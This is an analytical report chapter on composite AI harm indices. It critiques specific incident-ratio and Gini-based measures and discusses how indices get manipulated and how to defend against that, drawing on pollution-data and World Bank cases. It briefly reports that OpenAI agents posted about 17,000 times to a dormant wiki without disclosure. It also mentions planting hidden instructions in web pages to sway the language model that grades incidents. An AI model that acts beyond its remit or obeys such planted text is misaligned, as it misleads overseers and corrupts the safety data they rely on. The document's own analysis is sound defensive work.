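Compilers cannot avoid the problem by ranking the years separately for each harm and then comparing them by majority. Suppose the order from worst year to least bad was 2024, 2025, 2026 for fraud, 2025, 2026, 2024 for privacy, and 2026, 2024, 2025 for false posts. Two of the three harms were worse in 2024 than in 2025, two were worse in 2025 than in 2026, and two were worse in 2026 than in 2024, so this method identifies no worst year. The OECD relates such cycles to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems which implies that no rule for combining rankings has every desirable property.

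The best argument for a single figure is that readers will combine the indicators anyway. A minister can cite the fall in privacy breaches, and the opposition can cite the rise in fraud. Sherman and colleagues make this point about crime statistics, where people can pick the offences that suit their story. An index with weights fixed in advance makes this harder. It is also more likely to attract press coverage, and with it the attention of politicians.

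Both sides could accept a test of whether the headline depends on the weights. If privacy and information harm are both at 70 and fraud is at 180, the arithmetic mean exceeds 100 only when fraud has more than 27% of the weight. The OECD describes a simulation that draws each weight at random between 0 and 1, then divides each by their sum. Here, about 62% of draws would show a rise in harm. That is too close to an even split to support a headline in either direction, so the publishers should report the three harms separately. If fraud were at 90 instead, every possible set of weights would show a fall, and people could accept the headline without agreeing on the weights.

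## Two attempts at a composite AI harm index, examined

Two research teams have computed composite measures of AI harm from real records. A team led by an AI insurance company compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. A group of statisticians and computer scientists in Italy, Greece and Spain ranked kinds of harm by the severity of recorded incidents. Both published enough detail for outsiders to check much of the arithmetic.

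### The incident-to-usage ratio

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, argues that insurers can profitably cover AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight. The report's first appendix tries to create an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI and carried out the analysis. The company benefits if other insurers see AI risk as manageable, although the report warns that the worst losses seem to be growing.

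The appendix combines four series into an incident index and five into a usage index.

| Index | Series | Reported gap in the 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database | None |
| Incidents | Lawsuits over generative AI, from a George Washington University database | None |
| Incidents | OpenAI's disclosures: notices and moderation actions under the Digital Services Act, and content reported to NCMEC | Only the NCMEC reports exist |
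| Incidents | Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts, and content reported to NCMEC | No figure for bans, and zero reports |
| Usage | Monthly users of Google's Gemini | None |
| Usage | Weekly users of ChatGPT | None |
| Usage | Daily messages to ChatGPT | No figure |
| Usage | Tokens processed by all providers | None |
| Usage | Business spending on access to AI models | None |

Trout and colleagues say they divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results within each index. All series have equal weight except spending, which counts twice because the other usage series mostly reflect consumers. The spending estimates come from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has revised its 2023 total for generative AI spending to exclude inference, the cost of running models. The index uses a narrower series, but a similar revision to it would change every later value,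 because 2023 is the base year.

In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable, and its automated removal of the links made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues sensibly excluded these removals, because counting them would have made one product decision look like a surge in abuse.

With 2023 set to 1, the incident index was 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index was 19.26. Recorded incidents per unit of use therefore appear to have fallen by about four fifths, to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

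### Two fair headlines

A newspaper could accurately report these results as either "AI incidents almost quadruple" or "AI incidents per use down 80%". Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar data. Booth wrote in January 2026 that incidents were rising steadily. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the rise in incidents counted by Stanford's AI Index, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can make it safe. Trout and colleagues present their ratio under the heading "Good News: The Technology Is Maturing".

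The rate suits an insurer that charges by usage, as Trout and colleagues recommend. But even an insurer could go wrong by relying on it, because it gives every incident the same weight. An Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 would add one to an incident count. So would the false claims in Google's AI search results that led to a 2025 lawsuit and had cost Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If the average loss per incident rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025, the expected loss per unit of use rose too, even though the rate fell by 80%.

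### Leaving out one series at a time

Leave-one-out analysis, a form of sensitivity analysis, recomputes an index with each series removed in turn to see whether any single series drives the result. Trout and colleagues applied it to both indices and to the ratio.

| | All series | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index, 2025 | 3.77 | 2.54 (without OpenAI's disclosures) | 5.94 (without the AI Incident Database) |
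| Usage index, 2025 | 19.26 | 15.13 (without Gemini users) | 33.58 (without ChatGPT users) |
| Ratio, 2025 | 19.6% | 11.2% (without ChatGPT users) | 30.9% (without the AI Incident Database) |

They then removed every pair of series, for a total of 45 recomputed ratios. The ratio fell in 44 of them. It rose only when they removed the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits together, which left the companies' disclosures as the only measure of incidents. The incident index then reached 145.8, and dividing that by the full usage index gives a ratio of about 760%. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the missing data for 2023 and conclude that their finding does not depend on any single source or pair.

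However, the 5.94 cannot be right if the incident index is a plain average. Four series that average 3.77 add up to 15.08, so after one is removed, the other three can average at most 15.08 / 3 = 5.03, even if the removed series had fallen to zero. Missing data explains part of the discrepancy, because Anthropic's series has no usable 2023 baseline (the value is absent or zero). If the index left that series out, the remaining three would add up to 11.31, and removing one of them would leave an average of at most 11.31 / 2 = 5.66, which is still below 5.94.

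The published numbers do fit a harmonic mean, which is the number of items divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The growth of each series can be calculated from the appendix: incidents in the AI Incident Database grew about 2.18 times, lawsuits 3.03 times and OpenAI's disclosures 145.8 times.

```
all three series:                  3 / (1/2.18 + 1/3.03 + 1/145.8) = 3.77
without the AI Incident Database:  2 / (1/3.03 + 1/145.8)          = 5.94
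without OpenAI's disclosures:      2 / (1/2.18 + 1/3.03)           = 2.54
```

A harmonic mean also reproduces the usage figures if messages and tokens contributed nothing. The leave-one-out results then imply that Gemini's users grew about 107-fold, ChatGPT's 8.45-fold and spending 25-fold. The appendix separately reports that spending grew 25-fold, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

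An analyst can produce a harmonic mean by accident, by dividing each series by its 2025 value instead of its 2023 value, averaging the results and then rescaling the average so that 2023 equals 1. The index's 2025 value is then exactly the harmonic mean of the growth factors. Whether or not this happened, the type of average makes a very large difference here, as the table shows by applying three types to the reconstructed growth factors. The geometric mean gives the same answer whichever year is the base.

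| Type of average | Incident index, 2025 | Usage index, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic (fits the published results) | 3.8 | 19.3 | 20% |
| Geometric | 9.9 | 27.4 | 36% |
| Arithmetic (the method the appendix describes) | 50.3 | 41.4 | 122% |

Under the method that Trout and colleagues describe, recorded incidents per unit of use would have risen by 22%. OpenAI's disclosures caused this increase. Without them, the arithmetic version of the ratio drops from 122% to 6%, so a leave-one-out analysis would have exposed the problem. The harmonic mean masked it because a series that grows 146-fold influences a harmonic mean much less than one that doubles.

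OpenAI's series should not have much influence. Its only 2023 value is the number of pieces of content reported to NCMEC, and that number rises when a company scans more uploads. The series will probably jump again in the next edition, since OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026.

The direction of the finding is more credible than its size. In both incident series with complete data, recorded incidents grew more slowly than ChatGPT's users, the slowest-growing measure of use. Incidents in the AI Incident Database per user fell to about 26% of their 2023 level, and lawsuits per user to about 36%. The fall was much smaller in the appendix's one comparison within a single company. OpenAI's moderation counts grew 5.1 times from 2024 to 2025 while messages grew 5.8 times, so moderation counts per message fell by only about an eighth.

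### A bias that every series shares

Leave-one-out analysis can show that a result depends on one unusual series, but it cannot reveal an error that affects every series. Suppose that AI use and AI harm both grow 19-fold between the first year and the third, so AI becomes no safer, and that four separate sources each record 10% of the harm in the first year but only 2% in the third. Each source's count grows 19 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 3.8 times, so the ratio of incidents to use falls to 20% of its first-year level. Dropping any one or two sources still gives 20%. The result would pass every leave-one-out test, but the conclusion that AI had become safer would be wrong.

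It is quite plausible that news-based sources record a falling share of harm. Journalists and database editors don't have 19 times as many hours as they did in 2023, and a chatbot's false statement is no longer very newsworthy. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting "heavily dominates" the effect of greater media attention on the AI Incident Database. The lawsuit series may also be missing more cases each year. It contains 173 suits for 2023 to 2025 combined and grew by an average of 74% a year. Trout and colleagues also cite a count of about 800 suits over AI by US consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% on 2024. The two counts surely use different definitions, but the gap is large.

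The companies' disclosures probably err in the other direction, because better detection raises the reported figures. Trout and colleagues argue that these series also include prevented harms and duplicate notices, which would make the true decline steeper than reported. That follows only if those entries grew as a share of the total. If duplicates made up a third of notices every year, they would cancel out when the team divided each year's figure by the first year's.

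The incident index also mixes actual harm, thwarted attempts at misuse and allegations in court, and doesn't separate near misses, so Trout and colleagues admit that its "construct validity is weak". Some entries involve no harm by AI. For example, their keyword filter lets through a Beijing lawsuit over the copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Trout and colleagues fairly describe the exercise as directional, with three annual data points and no claim to statistical significance, so the ratio is a useful prompt for further research but a poor headline statistic.

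### The Gini index and AI Harmonics

Severity grades cause a different problem, since any average of them depends on the numbers compilers assign to them. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *AI Harmonics* by adapting the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality.

The Gini index starts from a Lorenz curve. To draw one for fraud losses, an analyst lines up the victims from the smallest loss to the largest, then plots the share of victims counted so far against their share of the total loss. Suppose three victims lose $1,000 each and a fourth loses $7,000. The first three are 75% of the victims but account for only 30% of the losses, so the curve sags far below the straight line that equal losses would produce. The index measures the sag:

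```
Gini = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)
     = 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45
```

The Gini index measures how unequally people share a harm, not how much harm there is. If all four victims lost $7,000, the index would be 0, even though total losses would have nearly tripled.

Grades cannot be added up the way dollars can, so Vei and colleagues replaced the Lorenz curve with one that needs only the order of the grades. They call the area under it the AIH score. The formula looks complicated but simplifies to:

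```
AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / number of ranks
```

The AIH score is therefore an average rank on a scale from 0 to 1, not the measure of concentration the paper describes. It also numbers the grades 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes equal steps between them, the assumption Vei and colleagues set out to avoid. They present the score's close agreement with an older measure, the Criticality Index, as evidence that it works, but they also prove that each can be calculated exactly from the other, so the two would agree on any data.

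The data were 816 annotations that experts made in spring 2024 on incidents from the AIAAIC repository. Each annotation records a kind of harm and the group that suffered it, but not the severity. Vei and colleagues therefore ranked the nine groups, from artists and content creators (1) through workers (5), users (6) and vulnerable groups (7) to the general public (9). On this scale, an artist's death would rank below a minor annoyance to the public. Vei and colleagues call the order illustrative and invite users of the index to choose their own.

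Political and economic harm had the highest AIH score, 0.85, and financial and business harm the lowest, 0.51. The abstract concludes that political and physical harms need urgent mitigation. But the 0.85 score means only that the victims in records of political harm have an average rank of about 8.2, between the government and the general public. Ranking the nine groups differently could give the same records a score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, so the illustrative order gives political harm nearly the highest score possible.

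Vei and colleagues also ran robustness tests. They swapped neighbouring groups in the order up to five times, and the resulting harm rankings correlated with one another at 0.97 or more. They deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the top and bottom places hardly changed. But these tests stay close to the starting point. Reversing the order of nine groups takes 36 swaps of neighbours, and a full reversal turns every AIH score into 1 minus itself. Political harm would then come last with 0.15 and financial harm first with 0.49. Random deletion leaves the proportions roughly unchanged. The ranking of harms mostly reflects the ranking of victims, and nobody claims to have justified that ranking.

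### When the same harm comes last and first

Giudici and colleagues extended the method in September 2026 to data with actual severity grades. They used 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker. A language model had given each incident three grades for each of ten kinds of harm, covering direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, which makes 44,940 grades in all. The researchers calculated AIH scores separately for each of the three types of grade, then introduced a measure that combines them, the relative distance-Gini.

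| Kind of harm | AIH score, direct harm | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 0.4500 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 0.4612 |

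The AIH ranking is the reverse of the distance-Gini ranking, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places. Environmental harm has the lowest AIH score and the highest distance-Gini, while malicious content has the highest AIH score and the lowest distance-Gini. Giudici and colleagues also calculated a third measure, the volume-Gini, and its ranking is the exact reverse of the AIH ranking.

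The reason is that the distance-Gini doesn't measure severity. Giudici and colleagues counted how many incidents fell into each of the five grades, from negligible to catastrophic, and measured how unequal those five counts were:

```
R = 1 / (2 × d × n²) × Σ over all pairs of grades i, j of
    √( Σ over the d types of ((count_i − count_j) / mean count)² )
```

Here n is 5, the number of grades, and d is 3, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. If all incidents fall in one grade, that grade's count is five times the mean count and the other four counts are zero, so the distance between the full grade and an empty one is √(3 × 5²) = 8.66. The sum includes eight such pairs, counting each in both directions, so R = 8 × 8.66 / 150 = 0.462, whichever grade is full.

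The next table shows both measures for four invented kinds of harm, assuming the same grades for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The AIH scores use the six levels in the MIT data, which include a grade of 0.

| Invented distribution of incidents | AIH score | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| All negligible | 0.250 | 0.462 |
| 70% negligible, 30% catastrophic | 0.450 | 0.393 |
| 20% in each of the five grades | 0.583 | 0 |
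| All catastrophic | 0.917 | 0.462 |

A harm that is always negligible gets the same distance-Gini as one that is always catastrophic. A harm that is catastrophic in a fifth of cases can get zero. Environmental harm ranked first because the records contain almost none of it. Its distance-Gini of 0.4612 is almost exactly the value for a harm whose cases all have the same grade, which here is "negligible". The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident in its tracker has a direct environmental grade above negligible, and the negligible grade includes incidents with no environmental harm.

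The measure can also fall as harm becomes more severe. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer negligible grades each year. As incidents spread from the lowest grade into higher ones, the distance-Gini falls. A regulator who used the measure to set priorities would pay less attention to malicious content as it got worse.

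More accurate grades wouldn't fix this, because even perfect grades would put environmental harm first on the distance-Gini. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says, based on research it has yet to publish, that its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

Giudici and colleagues warn that high values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity, higher prevalence", more victims or greater importance to society. But the abstract still presents the results as a possible guide to which harms deserve a closer look when officials set priorities. A measure that doesn't reflect severity, frequency or the number of victims is of little use for that, and many officials will read only the abstract.

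Of the two, the AIH score at least moves in the right direction when grades get worse. But neither can serve as a headline harm index, because both depend only on proportions. If every kind of incident doubled and the grades stayed in the same proportions, no score would change. An ordinary Gini index could still be useful beside a total, to show whether a few people bear most of a harm that has a numerical unit, such as money lost to fraud.

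A compiler can catch errors like these in an afternoon by testing the formula on invented data before using real data. The invented cases should have an order nobody would dispute, such as a year of trivial incidents and a year of deaths. If the formula ranks them equally, it does not measure harm. For an index of growth, a good invented case has two series that double and one that grows a hundredfold. The plain average of the growth factors is about 35 and the harmonic mean is about 3, and a compiler who had seen both numbers would have known to justify the choice between them.

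## How an index can be manipulated, and the defences

Testing an index on invented data can expose a bad formula, but not false inputs. Once an index affects sales, fines or elections, some of the people who supply or process its data will want a particular result, and they can often get it without changing the formula.

### Who could move the figure

Developers have the most opportunities to manipulate an index. They can scan fewer conversations, which lowers the number of accounts they ban. They can reclassify an injury as a near miss or as user error, which takes it out of the headline count. They can keep a case out of the press by settling it with a confidentiality clause. They can also lobby over definitions, which affects every future case. If an index takes its definition of serious injury from a statute, and legislators narrow that definition to injuries that need a hospital stay,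 the index will fall even though no one is safer.

Campaigners and rivals can push an index up. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and a text generator can produce plausible ones with little effort. If a rival sent 500 fake reports about one company and each took five minutes to check, the editors would need about 42 hours to reject them all, which would delay their review of real incidents. Automated accounts could repeat this every week.

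Governments can press a publisher about their country's score, and a publisher can change its method to please a funder.

A newer way to manipulate an index is to word text so that it influences the language model that sorts or grades incidents. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in its monitor, concerns a company reorganisation. The monitor's explanation for the label begins with the article's mention of models that could enable bioweapons. If a reporter had described the same reorganisation without mentioning bioweapons, the model might have discarded the story. A press office could exploit this with bland wording, and a campaigner with alarming wording. Either could also hide instructions to the model in a web page. Compilers can measure the problem with little effort by rewriting a sample of articles in a calmer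 or more dramatic tone, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the grades.

### Pollution readings just under a threshold

The best-documented manipulation of a public index concerns air quality in China. The central government graded cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when the air pollution index was below 100. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automated monitors earned up to 20 points:

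```
points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) / 55%
```

A city earned full marks if at least 85% of the days in a year were blue-sky days, meaning days with an air pollution index of 100 or below, and no marks if fewer than 30% were. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about 0.1 points. A city gained nothing by cutting its index from 300 to 101 on a given day, but it could gain about 0.1 points by recording 99 when the true figure was 101. Local officials' promotions depended partly on these results.

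Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily pollution readings for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. Nobody can control air pollution precisely, so the number of days at each pollution level should change smoothly across the threshold for a "blue-sky day". A sudden drop just above the threshold suggests that officials altered or discarded readings. They tested pollutant concentrations instead of the index, because an index whose slope changes at a threshold can produce a jump even with unaltered data. For coarse particles (PM10), 61 cities, or 55% of those tested, had a statistically significant drop, compared with about six expected by chance. They found no evidence of manipulation for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely prevented a city from recording a blue-sky day.

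The suspicious patterns were more likely on clear days with little wind, when a false reading is hard to notice. The rules also let a city calculate a daily average from only 12 hours of valid PM10 data, so it could drop the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive. Temporary factory closures could make readings cluster below the threshold, although closures should not produce a sharp break. The test also cannot detect a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading.

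A change in technology exposed this second kind of cheating. China connected its monitors, in stages with deadlines from January 2013, to a national system that sent readings to the central government in real time. The method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after the switch. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average afterwards, while satellite measurements showed no jump, so the old reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Of the 74 cities analysed individually, 33 had significantly under-reported.

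The false figures probably harmed residents. Greenstone and colleagues report that online searches for face masks tripled after the switch, although the government was also telling the public more about pollution at the time.

*Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) compares local governments' readings with those of US diplomatic monitors in five cities. Its results suggest that some local governments still misreported between 2015 and 2017, after monitoring was automated, particularly on high-pollution days. An AI regulator should expect misreporting even with a live data feed. A live feed would leave developers less time to edit the numbers than a half-yearly report does, but they would still control the software that decides what counts as misuse.

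### Cleaner air on monitored days

Polluters can also distort an index by behaving better when they know someone is measuring. Many American particle monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that EPA publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution around these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. The air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, and the gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-in-six-day monitor shut down.

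Local governments may have helped lower pollution on monitored days. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely on those days to issue a public advisory asking people to pollute less. The average would then be too low even if every reading were accurate.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger gaps. Fine particle pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a one-in-three-day schedule were off, and about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. The 4% gap matters because daily monitors have no scheduled days off, and the inspectors warned that agencies could switch monitors off when they expected bad air. They found no proof of malice at any site, but 18% of the sites where air was worse when monitors were offline would have gone from meeting the legal standard to failing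 it.

An AI company that knew reviewers would sample conversations in the first week of each quarter could tighten its filters for that week. The reviewers should therefore draw their sample from the whole quarter and choose the days after they have passed.

### How the World Bank's ranking fell apart

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries each year by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in two editions. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how managers changed the results.

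In October 2017 the finished report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking, and the World Bank was asking China and its other member countries for more capital. The investigators do not suggest that the officials acted improperly. Aides to the Bank's president asked how China would rank if Hong Kong's data were included, and the answer was 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. Another idea was to use the higher of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of a weighted average, but this would have raised other countries' scores too.

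A small group then looked for data points open to "reasonable question" that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three, including the credit China received for a law on secured loans. China's score rose by less than one point, enough to lift it seven places, back to 78th. In a statement quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

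In the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data to lift it above Jordan in a list of the most improved countries, after a check had confirmed that Jordan's data were correct. A senior official also rushed in a new method for scoring the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The new method also changed the scores of many other countries. Staff said that rushing it in broke the Bank's practice of announcing changes an edition ahead, but none could produce a written rule.

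The Bank also sold governments advice on business regulation, so it had a financial interest in showing that its clients improved. An institute that published an AI harm index and sold safety audits to developers would have the same conflict of interest.

Staff feared for their jobs and reported the problems only in June 2020, after the official they feared most had left. The World Bank (2021) ended the Doing Business report in September 2021. Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, says in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair vindicated earlier warnings about how easily country rankings could be manipulated.

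### Why punishing high counts teaches silence

Suppose two companies' products each cause 100 harms a year. The first investigates complaints thoroughly and records 80 of the harms, while the second records 20. If a regulator fines companies $10,000 for each recorded harm, the careful company pays $800,000 and the careless one $200,000. The careful company could save $600,000 by investigating as badly as its competitor, without making its product any safer. A headline that ranked the two by recorded harms would create the same incentive.

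Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. The two goals usually require opposite designs, because people will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them.

Aviation separates reporting from punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots and airlines, but it also maintains at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, controllers, technicians and others. The best-known confidential system, which began in 1976, sends reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes the names. Except in cases of accidents and crimes, the FAA does not use these reports against the people who filed them. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation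 if the person reported it within ten days.

Confidential reports are good for finding hazards but poor for counting them, because the number of reports depends on how many people choose to report. Coverage can be high when reporting carries little blame. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of commercial aircraft's collisions with wildlife are reported to the FAA, but pilots don't lose their licences over these collisions.

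For AI, a body without enforcement powers could receive confidential reports from engineers, doctors and benefit officers. The reports would give compilers a list of incidents that does not depend on the news, which they need to estimate how many incidents are missing from every database. Removing names and places to keep the reports confidential would make them harder to match to incidents in other lists. Victims must keep the right to sue, so immunity for reporting should cover only the regulator's penalty for an honest mistake.

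### What developers have promised to disclose

Developers have begun to promise their own disclosure rules. In early September 2026, outside researchers who had reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history of a dormant German wiki for software developers reported that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts there. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role and admitted that it had not disclosed the episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks, and the episode did not fit neatly into the reporting categories of the EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed.

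*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the disclosure framework that OpenAI published on September 16. Any employee may flag a case of a model misbehaving, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders.

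The deadlines are short, but OpenAI decides which track a case goes on, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. The earliest of the six incidents it disclosed with the framework happened the previous October. Constantin (2026) notes in *Not solved* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs, so none belongs in an index of harm from deployed AI.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) offers anonymous channels and forbids retaliation. Such a policy is necessary, but the World Bank also had rules against retaliation, and its staff still kept quiet.

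A conduct index could track the share of known incidents that a company disclosed before outsiders found them. The wiki incident would lower OpenAI's score, and its six later disclosures would raise it.

### Defences and what they cost

**Sources that no single party controls.** Satellites and embassy monitors exposed false pollution readings because local officials could not edit their data. An independent source can be much cruder than the official one and still reveal a bias. The satellite data Zou used came from one snapshot a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, of squares ten kilometres wide. For AI, surveys of victims and test conversations run by outsiders could provide a similar check. They cost money every year, even when they find nothing wrong.

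**Random audits.** The EPA could save money by monitoring on a fixed schedule because predictable visits are easy to organise. Zou cites 1993 estimates that a site costs $21,000 a year to monitor one day in six and $41,000 to monitor every day, so daily monitoring at about 600 sites would cost roughly $12 million more a year. An AI auditor who cannot afford continuous checks should keep the dates secret and visit more often when a company is close to a legal limit, since that is when the company gains most from cheating.

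**Penalties for concealment.** Honest reporting has to be the cheaper choice:

```
chance of detection × penalty for concealment > cost of reporting a bad figure
```

If a bad figure would cost a company $2 million in lost sales and auditors catch one concealment in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter concealment. If they catch one in four, the threshold falls to $8 million. Regulators would have to prove that the concealment was deliberate, which is slow and expensive, but penalising honest oversights too would discourage companies from reporting incidents.

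An AI index should use measured quantities, such as the money that victims lost, instead of counting cases above some limit. China's air-quality score for cities rose smoothly with the share of blue-sky days, but a day counted as blue only if pollution was below a set limit, which encouraged cheating on days near the limit. The index should also publish scores without ranks, since a change of less than one point moved China seven places in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. The drawback of avoiding limits and ranks is that the public finds categories easier to act on. Publishers can still show categories, provided that no reward or penalty depends on them.

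Publishers should fix the rules before the data arrive, number each version and hold every change until the next edition, although this may leave a known flaw in place for a year. Machen and colleagues recommended that senior managers approve changes to the method. That would stop a single official from rushing a change through, but in 2017 the pressure came from the institution's leaders, so a board outside the institution would be safer.

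**Public raw data.** The World Bank's *General Methodology* for Business Ready (B-READY), the successor to *Doing Business*, promises detailed public data and reproducible results. *B-READY 2025* records that reviewers reran the calculations, which took about 35 minutes. It also lists a hash for each data file, so that users can tell whether anyone has altered it since. A hash of the final file would not have exposed the changes to China's data, because staff made them before publication. Compilers should therefore publish hashes as the data come in. Some B-READY data remain restricted, and AI incident records contain victims' private details, so outsiders will rarely be able to check everything.

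**Comparison with independent measurements.** The EPA inspectors recommended regularly screening official readings against independent measurements, and the agency agreed. Suppose a developer's reviewers find misuse in 0.10% of conversations and outside auditors find it in 0.15%. The next year the developer reports 0.06% and the auditors find 0.14%. The developer's figure has fallen by 40% and the auditors' by only 7%, so the compilers should ask what the developer changed before they publish an improvement. To be confident of such a difference, the auditors would need samples of tens of thousands of conversations. They would also need access to conversations that users believed were private.

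## Publishing the index

Audited figures can still mislead people if the publisher presents them badly. Publishers can learn from the successes and failures of the US terror alert, the nuclear event scale and the Doomsday Clock, which each reduce a complicated danger to something a newspaper can print in one line.

### Three older warning scales

In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour terror alert. It began at yellow ("elevated") and never went lower. By early 2006 officials had raised it to orange and lowered it again seven times. The Transparency Policy Project judged most of the warnings too vague to give officials, businesses or citizens a reason to act. *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, drew on questionnaires sent to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories. Respondents generally said they had received neither specific threat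 information nor guidance. Most federal agencies already kept heightened security at every alert level, so an orange alert changed little for them.

A task force reviewed the colour-coded alert system in 2009. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services and poorly for the public. The members split evenly over whether to keep colours, but they agreed that if colours stayed, the system needed substantial reform, including a cut from five levels to three. They also noticed that it had no clear procedure for lowering an alert. Aviation stayed at orange from August 2006 until the government scrapped the colours in 2011. Under the replacement system, each alert describes the threat, recommends steps to take and, according to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism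 Advisory System (NTAS)*, has an expiry date.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* grades single events instead of the state of a whole country. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below, and a level 0 for events with no safety significance. Governments rate their own events voluntarily. If the facts are incomplete, they can publish a provisional grade and later explain any difference from the final one. The IAEA warns against using the scale to compare countries, because serious events are rare and countries differ in how they report minor ones. An AI index could use such a scale for the rare disasters that its average leaves out.

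The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has set the Doomsday Clock since 1947, and in January 2026 moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. The Dispatch quotes its keepers as saying that it is "not a model spitting out a number". According to Scientific American, the artist who drew the first clock set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye". When the clock stood at three minutes, a blogger for the magazine asked whether its keepers would one day have to move it in seconds, as they now do. The New Statesman (2023) complains that the clock is always on red alert, since it has never shown more than 17 minutes to midnight.

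The Swiss business school IMD runs the *AI Safety Clock*, which concerns the risk of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and stood at 18 in March 2026. IMD sets it by combining expert opinion with a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. To explain the latest move, IMD (2026) cites new models, wider use of AI agents, military contracts and diverging regulation, but no measured change in harm. In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, the founder, Wade, described the original 29 minutes as "about halfway there", which makes sense only if the countdown began at 11 p.m. In February 2026, IMD's clock stood at 20 minutes to midnight, while *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), from the website INHUMAIN.AI, stood at eight. No evidence could settle which was right, because neither clock defines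 what a minute means.

These clocks may draw attention to a danger. A harm index should avoid the format because harm can fall as well as rise and has no endpoint that corresponds to midnight.

### One number, a few, or a dashboard

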